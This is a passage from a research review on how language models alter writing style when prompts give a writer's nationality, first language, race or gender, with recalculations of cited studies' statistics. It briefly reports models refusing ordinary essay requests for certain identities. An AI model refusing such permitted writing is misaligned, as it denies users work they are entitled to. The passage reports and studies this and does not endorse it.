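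The formula also has the odd effect of lowering the score when a model overuses a style, because P is then smaller than Q. GPT-3.5's excess cheerfulness is the most striking thing about its Parisians, yet it lowers their score by 0.25. Three styles that scored zero account for nearly all of the 8.78, and with the larger constant the total would be 4.9.

Total variation distance avoids these problems. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, so it is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with nothing in common. The last two columns of this table are also new calculations.

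| Persona | Model | Published divergence | Divergence with 10⁻⁶ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Llama 3 70B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Liberal | Mixtral 8x7B | 8.98 | 5.16 | 0.48 |
| Paris | Llama 3 70B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Paris | GPT-3.5 | 8.78 | 4.87 | 0.50 |
| Texas | Llama 3 70B | 4.21 | 2.30 | 0.24 |
| Texas | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.59 | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Texas | GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

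The comments Mixtral wrote as a liberal are further from the real comments than Llama's, but about three times as far, not thirteen times as in the published scores. For Texas, Llama is the worst imitator and GPT-3.5 the best by the published scores, but the order reverses under total variation, with Llama closest and GPT-3.5 furthest away. Malik and colleagues also cite high divergence from the models' default style as a sign that Texas has a distinct regional style. But Llama's Texan comments scored zero on three styles, which could produce a high divergence even if Texas had no distinct style.

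### Models that play learners of English

A first language can be a more precise cue than a place, because linguists know a lot about how particular languages affect a speaker's English. In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked five models to produce interviews with English learners whose first language was Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Thai or Urdu. They compared these interviews with transcripts of more than 400 real Asian learners. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B and two sizes of Llama 3, all from 2024.

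Besides naming a first language, the prompts included a sample conversation in that language with an English translation, and notes on features such as politeness and word order. They also included instructions to write as an intermediate speaker who makes grammatical mistakes ("He have"), has a limited vocabulary and says "um". The experiment therefore tests how well a model follows detailed instructions to sound like a learner, and does not show how a statement such as "I am Japanese" would change the style of a text such as a cover letter.

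Gao and colleagues measured eight features and, for each one, calculated a distance between the models' dialogues and those of real learners with the same first language, where 0 is a perfect match. They repeated the calculation for dialogues generated without information about a first language. The table shows GPT-4o's distances, averaged over the seven languages using the published figures.

| Feature | Example | Without first language | With first language | Languages that improved |
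|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "100 cars" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6 of 7 |
| Tense agreement | "I did a task yesterday" | 0.15 | 0.07 | 6 of 7 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "She is" | 0.44 | 0.13 | 7 of 7 |
| Modal verbs | "might", "should" | 0.16 | 0.09 | 6 of 7 |
| Quantifiers and numerals | "some", "ten" | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 of 7 |
| Noun-verb collocations | "drive a car" | 0.09 | 0.03 | 6 of 7 |
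| Reference words | "she", "him" | 0.54 | 0.25 | 7 of 7 |
| Speech acts | "Could you open the window?" | 1.32 | 0.72 | 7 of 7 |

The detailed prompt brought GPT-4o closer to real learners in 45 of the 56 combinations of language and feature. But its use of quantifiers, such as "some", became less like that of real learners for every language. Gao and colleagues suggest that models tend to write concise conversational English, which often omits these words. Qwen2.5 did better, improving on quantifiers for five of the seven languages, perhaps because its training included more Mandarin, where such words matter more to the grammar. Speech acts, such as requests and questions, improved but remained the furthest from real learners, especially for Korean (1.24) and Japanese (1.15).

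The researchers conclude that the models reproduced effects of the writer's first language, for example on tense agreement for Japanese, Korean and Mandarin and on noun-verb collocations for Urdu. Their figures support some of these claims better than others. For tense agreement, the distance fell from 0.31 to 0.03 for Japanese but only from 0.035 to 0.019 for Korean, where it was already small. For Urdu collocations, it fell from 0.035 to 0.010.

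A simulated Japanese speaker might also get closer to real Japanese speakers just by sounding like a learner of any background. Ruling this out would require showing that the simulated Japanese speaker is closer to real Japanese learners than to real Thai ones. The published distances can't show this, because they are only between each simulated group and its own human counterpart.

The distances also depend on how often a feature occurs, not on whether the speaker uses it correctly. A model could match the rate of tense agreement while making mistakes that no Korean speaker would make. GPT-4o itself marked the features in all the dialogues. Human checkers judged 84% of its annotations correct in a first check, and the team then improved the instructions.

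The sample dialogues suggest a learner style that varies little between languages. The simulated speakers of Mandarin, Cantonese, Urdu and Malay all search for words with "how to say", a phrase that the prompt supplied. GPT-4o's Thai speaker describes a garden with "Many flower, very beautiful", dropping the plural ending and the verb. Its Urdu speaker says "Lahore University I study", which follows Urdu word order and is plausibly a case of first-language transfer. A real learner in the transcripts restarts and repeats words, as in "I think that I have I maybe have 70 or 75 points", while the simulated speakers mostly leave words out. A few samples cannot show how general this difference is, but a count of eight features would miss it.

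### Academic prose and personal advice

A stated nationality may hardly change the grammar of a model's writing when the prompt doesn't ask for mistakes. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from 2025, write 270 introductions to research articles, half as British academics and half as Chinese ones. The personas were students or postdoctoral researchers, and the prompts also stated whether the postdocs worked in English or in Chinese. They used the same 45 writing tasks for every combination.

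The team first examined the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token as it writes. A simple classifier using these numbers identified the nationality stated in the prompt with 97% accuracy in cross-validation and made no errors on 54 texts held back for a final test. A classifier given only the words of the finished texts was right on 46% of those 54, no better than guessing.

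The grammar of the finished texts told the same story. The next table gives the percentage of sentences with each feature.

| Feature | British personas | Chinese personas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 6.6% | 8.3% | 0.28 |
| Boosters | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.62 |
| Modal verbs | 5.5% | 5.7% | 0.50 |
| Passives | 15.4% | 14.1% | 0.82 |

Boosters are words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim. Jackson and colleagues cite a study of human-written abstracts that found fewer hedges and more boosters in Chinese-medium journals than in English-medium ones. With about 870 sentences per nationality, the margin of error on the difference in hedges is roughly 2.5 percentage points, so the British texts may contain slightly more hedges, but the data rule out many more.

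The first classifier may have succeeded because the prompt stating the nationality remained available to the model throughout, so the model's hidden states could carry that information without affecting the text. The researchers did find differences in wording at the positions where the nationality signal was strongest. Words typical of the British personas there included "recognised" and "supervisory", and those typical of the Chinese personas included "globalization" and "international". These examples suggest a difference in topic and perhaps in spelling. The study covered only one small model, two nationalities and one genre, so it is limited evidence that nationality does not change academic style.

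Newer models change their style when a prompt states a first language, but the change does not match how they write in that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 600 online forum questions about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues. In one condition, the model answered in English as "a native Korean speaker" or a native speaker of one of 11 other languages. In the other, it received and answered the question in that language, and the researchers analysed an English translation of the answer.

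The persona answers used more positive and friendly words than the translated answers. A model judge also rated them less formal, less concrete and less attentive to other people's feelings. Asked about a boyfriend who keeps saying "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5's Korean persona suggested demanding that he take responsibility, while the answer written in Korean suggested explaining that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. The main pattern was the same with two rewordings of the persona prompt and with a second judge from another company.

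Won and Hu also made the models choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach. The models chose confrontation for 34.1% of the original English questions, 32.3% when given a native-speaker persona and 28.8% when working in the other language. The persona therefore lowered the rate of confrontation about a third as much as the change of language did.

Neither condition is a human baseline. A model's Korean answers may not resemble the advice that Koreans give. Translation can also change a text's formality, but the main patterns remained when Won and Hu kept only the best-translated questions. The experiment shows that researchers cannot use the instructions "write as a Korean speaker" and "write in Korean" interchangeably.

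### National varieties of English and switches of language

Asking a model for a national variety of English is more direct than stating a nationality, and the results can be cruder. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), a published conversation among linguists, Maria Kuteeva describes asking ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result began "People wey dey do research for different areas". This is close to Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language with its own grammar, and no Nigerian academic would submit it to an English-language journal. An abstract calls for Standard Nigerian English, which is much closer to British English.

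Esther Airemionkhale, another of the linguists, got Pidgin from a different chatbot with a similar request and points out that people also often confuse the two. Mair reports the same problem with Jamaican English, which came out full of Jamaican Creole. With British English, by contrast, Mair found that models could not keep up even the spelling for more than a few paragraphs before returning to American forms, let alone the vocabulary and grammar.

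The two failures may have a common cause. Internet users who want to sound Nigerian exaggerate widely recognised features, so text labelled "Nigerian English" may contain far more Pidgin than an ordinary Nigerian report does. Standard British prose is rarely labelled, so a model's default American style can take over. However, individual experts ran these trials without repeated prompts, counts or a list of model versions. The trials show that caricature happens, but not how often, and newer models may do better.

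A systematic test would need a standard for accurate grammar. *Trans-EnV* (2025), a framework for testing models on different Englishes, uses the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, in which 84 linguists recorded 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties. The atlas rates each feature in each variety on a scale from pervasive to absent. A researcher could check whether a model's Indian English uses the features that are pervasive in India and avoids those that are absent there. This check still would not settle the question for a cover letter, because a feature common in conversation may be out of place in formal writing. It would also miss errors in spelling and vocabulary.

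Many tests also give the model examples to copy. *EnDive* (2025), a dialect benchmark, gives the model sample sentences in a variety such as Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, before having it rewrite text in that variety. Good results would show that the model can imitate the samples, but wouldn't establish that it knows how Singaporeans write.

A model may also switch from English to another language. Lutz and colleagues gave models persona prompts in English and checked the language of the self-descriptions and social media profiles the models wrote. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. One profile mixed English and Spanish, with "Coffee, libros, y buena vibra". The words that distinguished the texts for Hispanic men included "hombre", "mi" and "que". Since "mi" and "que" are function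 words, the model had changed its grammar as well as its vocabulary.

Replacing the explicit label with a title and surname brought the rate of language switching close to zero. The researchers link this switching to the stereotype that members of some minorities are permanent foreigners. Hispanic is an American ethnic category, not a nationality, so a persona from Mexico or Spain might behave differently. The figures may understate how often Spanish appears, because the team assigned each text a single language and would have counted a mostly English profile with some Spanish as English.

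### Local names in a shared story

The evidence suggests that a model mostly changes the details of a story to suit a country, although a story gives it more freedom to adapt structure than a letter does. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Kenyan story". The stories contained national symbols and themes, but most had the same plot, in which the main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event.

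In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of an AI-generated story is specific to a country. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. A classifier trained on GPT-4o mini's stories identified the nationality almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.97. The team then masked the words most strongly associated with each nationality, and the classifier did no better than guessing once 11% of the vocabulary was masked. For the other models, this share ranged from 9% to 17%.

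The remaining text often followed a template. The phrase "there lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, followed by a name such as Arjun for India or Julien for France. In another common phrase, the boy "loved to play" cricket, baseball or hockey. After masking, stories for different nationalities also shared more four-word sequences. For GPT-4o mini, they were 74% as similar as stories for the same nationality before masking and 83% as similar afterward.

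The masking test probably makes the stories seem more alike, apart from names and places, than they are. The researchers trained the classifier on complete stories and did not retrain it on masked ones. Names and places made the complete stories easy to classify, so the classifier may not have learned to use subtler differences. Even after masking, stories for the same nationality were more alike than stories for different nationalities.

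Bhatt and colleagues compared the local words with a published list of stereotypes for each country and found few matches. For GPT-4o mini, Australia had the highest proportion of words on the list, at 1.9%. The matches were rated offensive on average for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, and neutral or harmless for 42. These stories therefore look more like one generic story with local names than like crude caricatures.

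In both studies, the stated nationality is that of the story or its reader, not the writer. A good Swedish author writing a story for an Indian child might well use an Indian name and a familiar plot. The results make it plausible that a model would also insert details based on a writer's nationality, but neither study tests this.

### What a nationality leaves open

The studies in this section differ partly because their prompts describe different facts about a person.

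| Wording or description in the prompt | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person from Mumbai | Origin or residence | Nationality, first language, proficiency in English |
| A native Korean speaker | First language | Country, nationality, proficiency in English |
| An intermediate learner who speaks Japanese | First language and proficiency | Nationality, residence |
| A Chinese postdoc working in English | Nationality, occupation and working language | First language, proficiency in English |
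| Rewrite this in Nigerian English | Variety of English | The writer, the level of formality |
| A story for an Indian child | The reader's nationality | Everything about the writer |

When a prompt states only a nationality, the model has to guess the rest of the writer's background, and researchers can easily mistake that guess for knowledge about the nationality. Suppose a model omits several articles from a cover letter after the prompt "I am Korean". This might be realistic, if unhelpful, for someone who began learning English two years ago, but it would be a caricature of a Korean who grew up in Leeds and speaks only English. The same letter would match one human baseline and fail another, and the prompt gives no reason to prefer either.

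The writer's proficiency matters most for grammar. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, models made learners' mistakes because the prompt asked for them, while in Jackson and colleagues', models wrote much the same English for Chinese academics as for British ones. Neither result supports the assumption that stating a nationality alone makes a model write like a learner. Where the writer lives matters more for conventions, since a Korean applying for a job in London may want a British-style letter and one applying in Seoul may not.

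Researchers could separate these influences by varying them one at a time. One set of prompts could keep the nationality Korean and change the first language, another could keep the first language and change where the writer lives, and a third could change only the writer's proficiency. If the model dropped articles whenever the prompt mentioned limited English, regardless of nationality, the stated proficiency would explain the effect. If it also dropped them for a Korean citizen described as a native speaker of English, it would be following a stereotype.

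## Comparisons with texts by real people from the same groups

The experiments with Reddit users and learners of English compared models with real people, but the prompts told the models to imitate a style. Asking a model for a university admission essay is closer to ordinary use. Applicants write these essays about themselves, and universities record each applicant's sex, race, home location and parents' education.

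### Essays for 29,232 applicants

For *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*, Cornell University researchers collected essays that 29,232 students sent to the engineering college of a selective American university. The students almost certainly wrote them without help from ChatGPT. The researchers then had eight models from 2024 answer the same essay questions: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large, Mistral Nemo, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3 8B.

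For each applicant, a model wrote two essays, one for an unidentified high-school student and one for a student with the applicant's own details. The request for the second essay might include "I am a female. I am Asian. I live in Salinas, CA", followed by a sentence about whether the student's parents had college degrees. Neither request told the model to write like a member of any group.

The researchers trained classifiers to tell the essays apart. One set used embeddings, and the other used word counts weighted toward words found in fewer essays. The table shows their average F1 scores. Guessing would score about 0.5.

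| Essays to tell apart | Embeddings | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human and model | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Model with and without a stated identity | 0.816 | 0.869 |

Including an identity in the prompt clearly affected the essays. The words most indicative of such a prompt included "Asian", "parent", "college-educated" and "California", which mostly repeat the prompt. In one GPT-4o essay, the narrator mentions growing up in South Carolina and feeling "like a bridge between two cultures". But the essays were still easy to distinguish from human ones. With or without an identity, the models favoured words such as "challenge", "journey" and "resilience", which echo the essay questions, while the applicants more often used "friend", "year", "still" and "although".

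The researchers also calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of essays. The next table gives the range of averages across groups of applicants.

| Pair of essays | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Model with and without the applicant's identity | 0.952–0.957 |
| Two applicants with similar backgrounds | 0.882–0.889 |
| Applicant and model | 0.852–0.863 |

The two essays a model wrote for the same applicant were far more alike than essays by two real applicants with the same background who answered the same question. Stating the identity hardly changed how close a model's essays came to the real ones. The effect sizes below are new calculations from the published test statistics, and a positive *d* means that the identity prompt brought the model's essays closer to the group's real essays.

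| Group | *t* | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| White | −6.79 | −0.03 |
| Asian | −7.66 | −0.04 |
| Latino | −2.09 | −0.02 |
| American Indian or Pacific Islander | −2.96 | −0.09 |
| Black | 2.33 | 0.02 |
| Parents without a college degree | 7.06 | 0.05 |

For four of the five racial groups, the essays became less similar to real ones. All these effects are tiny, and the results for Latino and Black applicants would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. The tests also appear to count each applicant as a different person for each model, which overstates the certainty of the results.

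### Why a visible change can leave the distance the same

Essays can be plotted as points, with the horizontal axis showing how model essays differ from human ones and the vertical axis showing how one group of applicants differs from the rest. In an invented example, real essays by most applicants lie around (0, 0), real essays by the group around (0, 1), and a model's default essays around (10, 0). The default essays are then √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, units from the group's real essays.

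If an identity prompt moves the model's essays to (10, 1), the model reproduces the group difference perfectly, but the distance falls only to 10. If the prompt moves them to (10, 3), the model triples the difference, and the distance is 10.2. A classifier could easily detect either move, but a measure of overall closeness would barely change, because the gap between human and machine writing is much larger than the gap between groups.

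The effects in the essay experiment could therefore reflect an accurate group difference, an exaggerated one or none at all. Determining which would require a gap ratio, which can't be calculated from the Cornell similarity scores because they don't compare one group with another. The scores are still relevant to applicants because they show that stating who the applicant is did not make these models' essays read more like those by people with the same background.

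The experiment's measures limit what it can show about style. Before counting words, the researchers removed common function words, including most of the pronouns and determiners that women and men use at different rates. The word-count classifier therefore could not have detected it if "I am a female" led a model to use "I" more and "the" less. The classifier recognised model essays almost perfectly, mainly from content words, but the filter left in a few grammatical words such as "although" and "would".

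The researchers used T5, an older language model from Google, to turn each token, including function words, into a list of 768 numbers, and averaged these lists over each essay. Like other ordinary embeddings, these averages mix style with topic, and a consistent change in punctuation might hardly affect them.

Each identity prompt stated four facts at once, so a change in the essay could come from the applicant's sex, race, location or parents. The location was that of the applicant's school, which is not the same as a nationality.

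Llama 3 8B refused disproportionately often to write essays for white men, so the researchers left it out of several analyses to avoid distorting them. That was reasonable for comparing styles, but the refusals were themselves an effect of the stated identity. Similarly, o1 refused many first-person requests in Fitzsimons and colleagues' essay audit.

### Whose style appears by default

Earlier work on admission essays found that models' default style resembled the writing of privileged male applicants. It compared essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of Latino applicants to the University of California and applicants to a private engineering school, using 76 of LIWC's word and punctuation categories. In categories where groups of applicants differed, the models' essays were mostly closer to those of men, students with college-educated parents and students from areas with more friendships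 across social classes.

The evidence that the model essays resemble those of privileged students is stronger than the evidence that they resemble those of men. When that comparison used all the categories together to find the real essay most similar to each model essay, the matches came from women more often than expected from women's share of applicants. For the private school, about 95% of the matches came from students with a college-educated parent, compared with 82% of applicants. In many single categories, the models also differed more from both women and men than women and men differed from each other, so being slightly closer to men in such a category does not mean that a model writes like a man.

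*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* found a much weaker resemblance to any particular group. It tested more models and compared whole essays instead of LIWC categories, so the two results may reflect different aspects of writing. Some of the earlier pattern remained, with essays generated for students with college-educated parents resembling those students' real essays more closely than essays generated for other students resembled theirs. The published test implies a *d* of about 0.2 for this difference, several times the effect of stating that a student's parents had no degree.

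GPT-4o's sentences resembled those of students from wealthier areas, but the life stories it wrote were not always privileged. In one essay, without any information about the applicant's family, it wrote, "As the son of immigrants, I have learned the value of hard work". "Son" fits the idea of a male default, though an immigrant family is at odds with the idea of a typical privileged American. The model may have learned that such stories are common in successful applications.

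### What rewriting does to a person's own style

Many people write a draft and ask a model to improve it. The draft reflects some of the writer's habits, so comparing it with the model's version shows whether the model preserves or replaces them. In this kind of experiment, the prompt contains no information about the writer.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. They scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures, including the type-token ratio and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then compared how much the scores varied before and after rewriting.

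The reported fall in variance is 21 to 50%, or 11 to 29% in standard deviation. The main table covers 12 combinations of model, type of text and instruction. Ten show significant falls, although one of these is about 18%, which is outside the reported range. In one of the two exceptions, variance rose by about 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, but this rise was not significant in the main test. The meaning changed little, so most of the convergence was probably in style.

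The team tested whether rewriting hides a writer's gender, using speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, half of them women. They trained classifiers on the original speeches and applied them to rewritten versions. The average F1 score for gender fell from 0.694 on the originals to 0.623 on the rewritten versions. Guessing would score 0.495, so the classifiers lost about a third of their advantage over guessing. Their predictions also shifted towards "male" (*d* = 0.37).

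This shift does not necessarily mean that the models imitate men. Rewriting may make a speech more formal and informational, and in the British books that Argamon and colleagues studied, features typical of men were also typical of nonfiction. A classifier trained on speeches could therefore label a rewritten speech as male because its register changed. The classifier may also have learned to recognise when a speech was given, since most women in Congress have served in recent decades and the researchers report balancing the sample by gender, party and age, but not by date.

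Rewriting seems to shrink some gender differences in the use of particular kinds of words without reversing them. Women used more social words than men in the original speeches (*d* = 0.36), and the difference was 0.28 in the rewritten ones. The difference in negative emotion words fell from 0.25 to 0.09 and was no longer significant, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not really have shrunk.

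Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) drew a milder conclusion in *Secret Keepers*, an earlier version of the research that used the same speeches but Llama 2 instead of Llama 3. They found that rewriting slightly weakened the classifiers and that significant declines were infrequent. They also corrected for the many combinations of classifier, model and instruction, while the later paper pools the results. Its test for gender has 1,371 degrees of freedom with only 710 speakers, so it must treat repeated analyses of the same speeches as separate evidence. That makes the size of the decline, 0.07, a better guide than its very small p-value.

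The same convergence may already affect human baselines. Sourati and colleagues tracked about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release, complexity varied less in all three collections. Past use of AI helped predict this drop in variation for stories and abstracts, but not for news. Like Utami and Sasano's work on first languages, this suggests that researchers should record when people wrote the texts used as baselines.

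### "Times more" in scientific abstracts

Pervez and Titus (2024), in *Inclusivity in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models preserve gender differences when they rewrite scientific abstracts. They used 418 abstracts by women and 946 by men, inferring gender from the authors' names. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large rewrote the abstracts without being told the authors' gender. The researchers then used LIWC to count words in the originals and the rewrites.

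The paper misreports two *t* statistics as ratios of word use. It states that women used 5.86 times more words than men and about seven times more "insight" words, such as "know" and "think", but these figures measure the size of each difference relative to its standard error. If the first figure were a ratio and men's abstracts averaged 200 words, women's would average well over 1,000.

A *t* statistic also depends on the number of texts. Multiplying it by √(1/418 + 1/946), or 0.0587, converts it to Cohen's *d*. The table gives these newly calculated values for six features.

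| Feature | Used more by | Original | Claude | Gemini | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | Women | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Insight words | Women | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Achievement words | Women | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Positive emotion | Men | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Positive tone | Men | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Politeness | Men | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

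The gender differences in the human-written texts are small to moderate. Pervez and Titus conclude that the models reflect and magnify these differences, but the results are mixed. The models roughly preserved the differences in length and insight words, enlarged those in achievement and positive emotion words, and reduced those in positive tone and politeness.

An increase in Cohen's *d* may not mean that the groups moved further apart, because *d* also rises when the texts within each group become more alike. If rewriting reduces the standard deviation by 29%, the largest fall implied by Sourati and colleagues' range, *d* becomes 41% larger even if the gap between the group averages stays the same. Claude's *d* for positive emotion is about 62% larger than the original, so greater uniformity might explain much of that increase. Comparing the raw rates of emotion words would show whether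 the gap itself grew.

Women and men may also have worked in different fields. An abstract about education is likely to contain more "insight" words than one about metallurgy, regardless of the author's gender. Since the models rewrote existing texts, their versions would keep much of any difference in subject. The experiment therefore measures how rewriting affects differences already present in a draft, not the models' own associations with women and men.

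### Self-descriptions with a stated race

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can make some groups' self-descriptions more uniform than others', though it studies race in the United States, not gender or nationality. In the study, 126 Americans answered six questions about their personalities, values and daily lives. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same questions in the role of 1,512 personas. The prompts stated race alone; race and age; race, age and gender; or all three plus occupation, nationality and relationship status.

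The team used log-odds ratios to find the words that distinguished each group from white people. For Hispanic personas, the models' list included "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa", "roots" and "arroz" (rice). The list from real Hispanic participants included "technical", "science", "god" and "learning". Its top ten contained no ethnic labels or foods, which is striking even though, with only 21 Hispanic participants, a few people could put a word on the list. The models' texts were also more positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment score was 0.81 for Hispanic personas and 0.48 for real participants.

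Most of these differences are in content. The researchers also used embeddings to measure how much texts within a group differed from one another. The next table gives the results when the prompt stated only a race.

| Group | Model personas | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

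Texts by real people varied about equally in every group. The models' texts varied slightly less than these for white personas and far less for the others. This supports Wang and colleagues' concern about "flattening" and adds the human comparison missing from Lutz and colleagues' similar finding.

The published scores need some caution because they are higher than the published formula allows. The formula averages one minus the cosine similarity, and for groups of this size that average cannot exceed about 1.05, because many text vectors cannot all point in opposite directions. The scores must therefore use another scale, perhaps one that doubles the average. The ranking still holds if the scale is the same for all groups.

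The researchers also report that the models' texts had higher "novelty", which they interpret as large differences between racial groups. But their formula measures how far the variety within a group departs from the variety in the whole collection, so a group of nearly identical texts scores as highly novel. Among the model personas, novelty rises exactly as variety falls, from white personas to American Indian ones. The novelty scores are therefore not separate evidence that the models exaggerate differences between groups.

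Differences in length may affect other results. The instructions asked participants for at least 500 words on each question, but the survey took at most 30 minutes. Few people could write the required 3,000 words in that time, so many answers were probably much shorter. Comparing their complexity with that of longer model answers would partly reflect the difference in length.

### Writing samples instead of group labels

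If a group label tells a model little about how someone writes, a sample of that person's writing might work better, but a few samples reveal little about a writer's group. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five American school essays, all by students from one of five racial or ethnic groups, and asked them to guess the group and then write new essays in its style.

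GPT-4 named the right group for 33% of the essays it produced and GPT-4o for 34%, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common groups. The real essays may contain only a weak signal of the writer's group. A smaller model trained on thousands of them identified the group in about 52.5% of new cases, compared with roughly 45% for always answering "white". The researchers wanted extra essays to train an automatic scoring system and did not measure how closely the new ones matched each group's style. A model may also have copied features of the samples without naming the right group.

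A model can imitate an individual without identifying any group. For *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, researchers in Australia chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. They gave three reviews by each person, about 2,100 words per reviewer, to six models that were all available by January 2026. Each model then wrote a review of a different kind of product in that person's style.

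The researchers compared the reviews using embeddings trained to recognise authors, which should capture style better than the averages in the admissions experiment. In the wider collection, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) averaged 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.265, the threshold that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. The table shows how often imitations succeeded and how many sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples, first with a simple instruction and then with a detailed one that forbade copying.

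| Writer | Successful imitations | Copied sentences, simple instruction | Copied sentences, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini succeeded largely by copying. It reused sentences such as "And THAT is all that matters to me", or replaced the name of a product and kept the rest. Reviewers naturally repeat themselves too, and their own two sets of three reviews had 58 exact matches. Most of the models repeated fewer of a reviewer's phrases than the reviewer did, so they missed part of that person's style, while Gemini repeated far more.

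Detailed instructions about style made little difference. They raised Gemini's success rate from 29% to 36% and Claude's from 2% to 3%, and lowered Grok's from 3% to zero. Reviewers with more consistent styles were easier to imitate, and this effect was significant for every model except DeepSeek. Since all 100 reviewers were unusually consistent, the models would probably imitate most people less well.

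These results apply to short prompts with a few samples. The researchers cite other work in which further training on one author's texts improved personalised writing, and more elaborate attacks with open models successfully impersonated an author in up to 78% of attempts. A model that fails to copy a style from three reviews may therefore still be able to learn it.

No model in the experiment received only a label such as "a woman from Ohio", so the experiment cannot show whether samples work better than labels. Its distances cannot be compared with the similarities in the admissions experiment, because the two experiments used different embeddings.

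For a direct test, researchers could ask a model to write as the same person three times, once with a group label, once with writing samples and once with both. They could then compare each result with an unseen text by that person on the same subject and in the same genre. They would also need to check for copied sentences, since a model could score well by repeating the writer's own words.

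## Studies in which a name or phrasing suggests who is writing

Users who never state their gender or nationality still give a chatbot clues to it. The chatbot's stored notes may include their first name, and the way they phrase a request is another clue. Researchers can test the effect of a name by changing it and leaving the rest of the prompt the same. Phrasing is harder to study because rewording a request may change the answer for reasons unrelated to who seems to be writing.

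### Name swaps in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues generated new answers to about 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT subscribers had sent, mostly in late 2023, with the user's name changed. They supplied the name through either Memory (ChatGPT's notes from earlier chats) or Custom Instructions (a profile that users write themselves). To compare genders, they chose 30 common American names, 15 for women and 15 for men.

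To find differences that nobody had thought to count, they had another model, GPT-4o, compare the answers in four steps:

1. GPT-4o read seven prompts at a time, each with one answer to a woman's name and one to a man's. Without knowing which group was which, it listed recurring differences in at most six words each.
2. It turned these into questions, such as "Which response uses simpler language?", and removed duplicates.
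3. It answered every question for every pair of answers, in both orders, and could reply that neither answer fitted.
4. The researchers kept the differences that remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

They call each surviving difference an axis of difference. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the answer to one group had more of the quality. Undecided pairs count half toward each group, and a score of 50% means no difference. The table gives some results for GPT-4o mini.

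| Task | Quality | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | Simpler language | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| All chats | More concise | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| Provide information and links | Simplified explanations | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Provide information and links | More formal | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Write a performance review | More formal | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Write a recommendation letter | Personal tone | 52.7% | 47.3% |
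| Recommend restaurants | Emotive expressions | 52.5% | 47.5% |

In most tasks, answers tended to be simpler and warmer for women's names and more formal and detailed for men's. Racial differences were even smaller. For example, answers to Asian names were more formal than answers to white names in 50.9% of comparisons.

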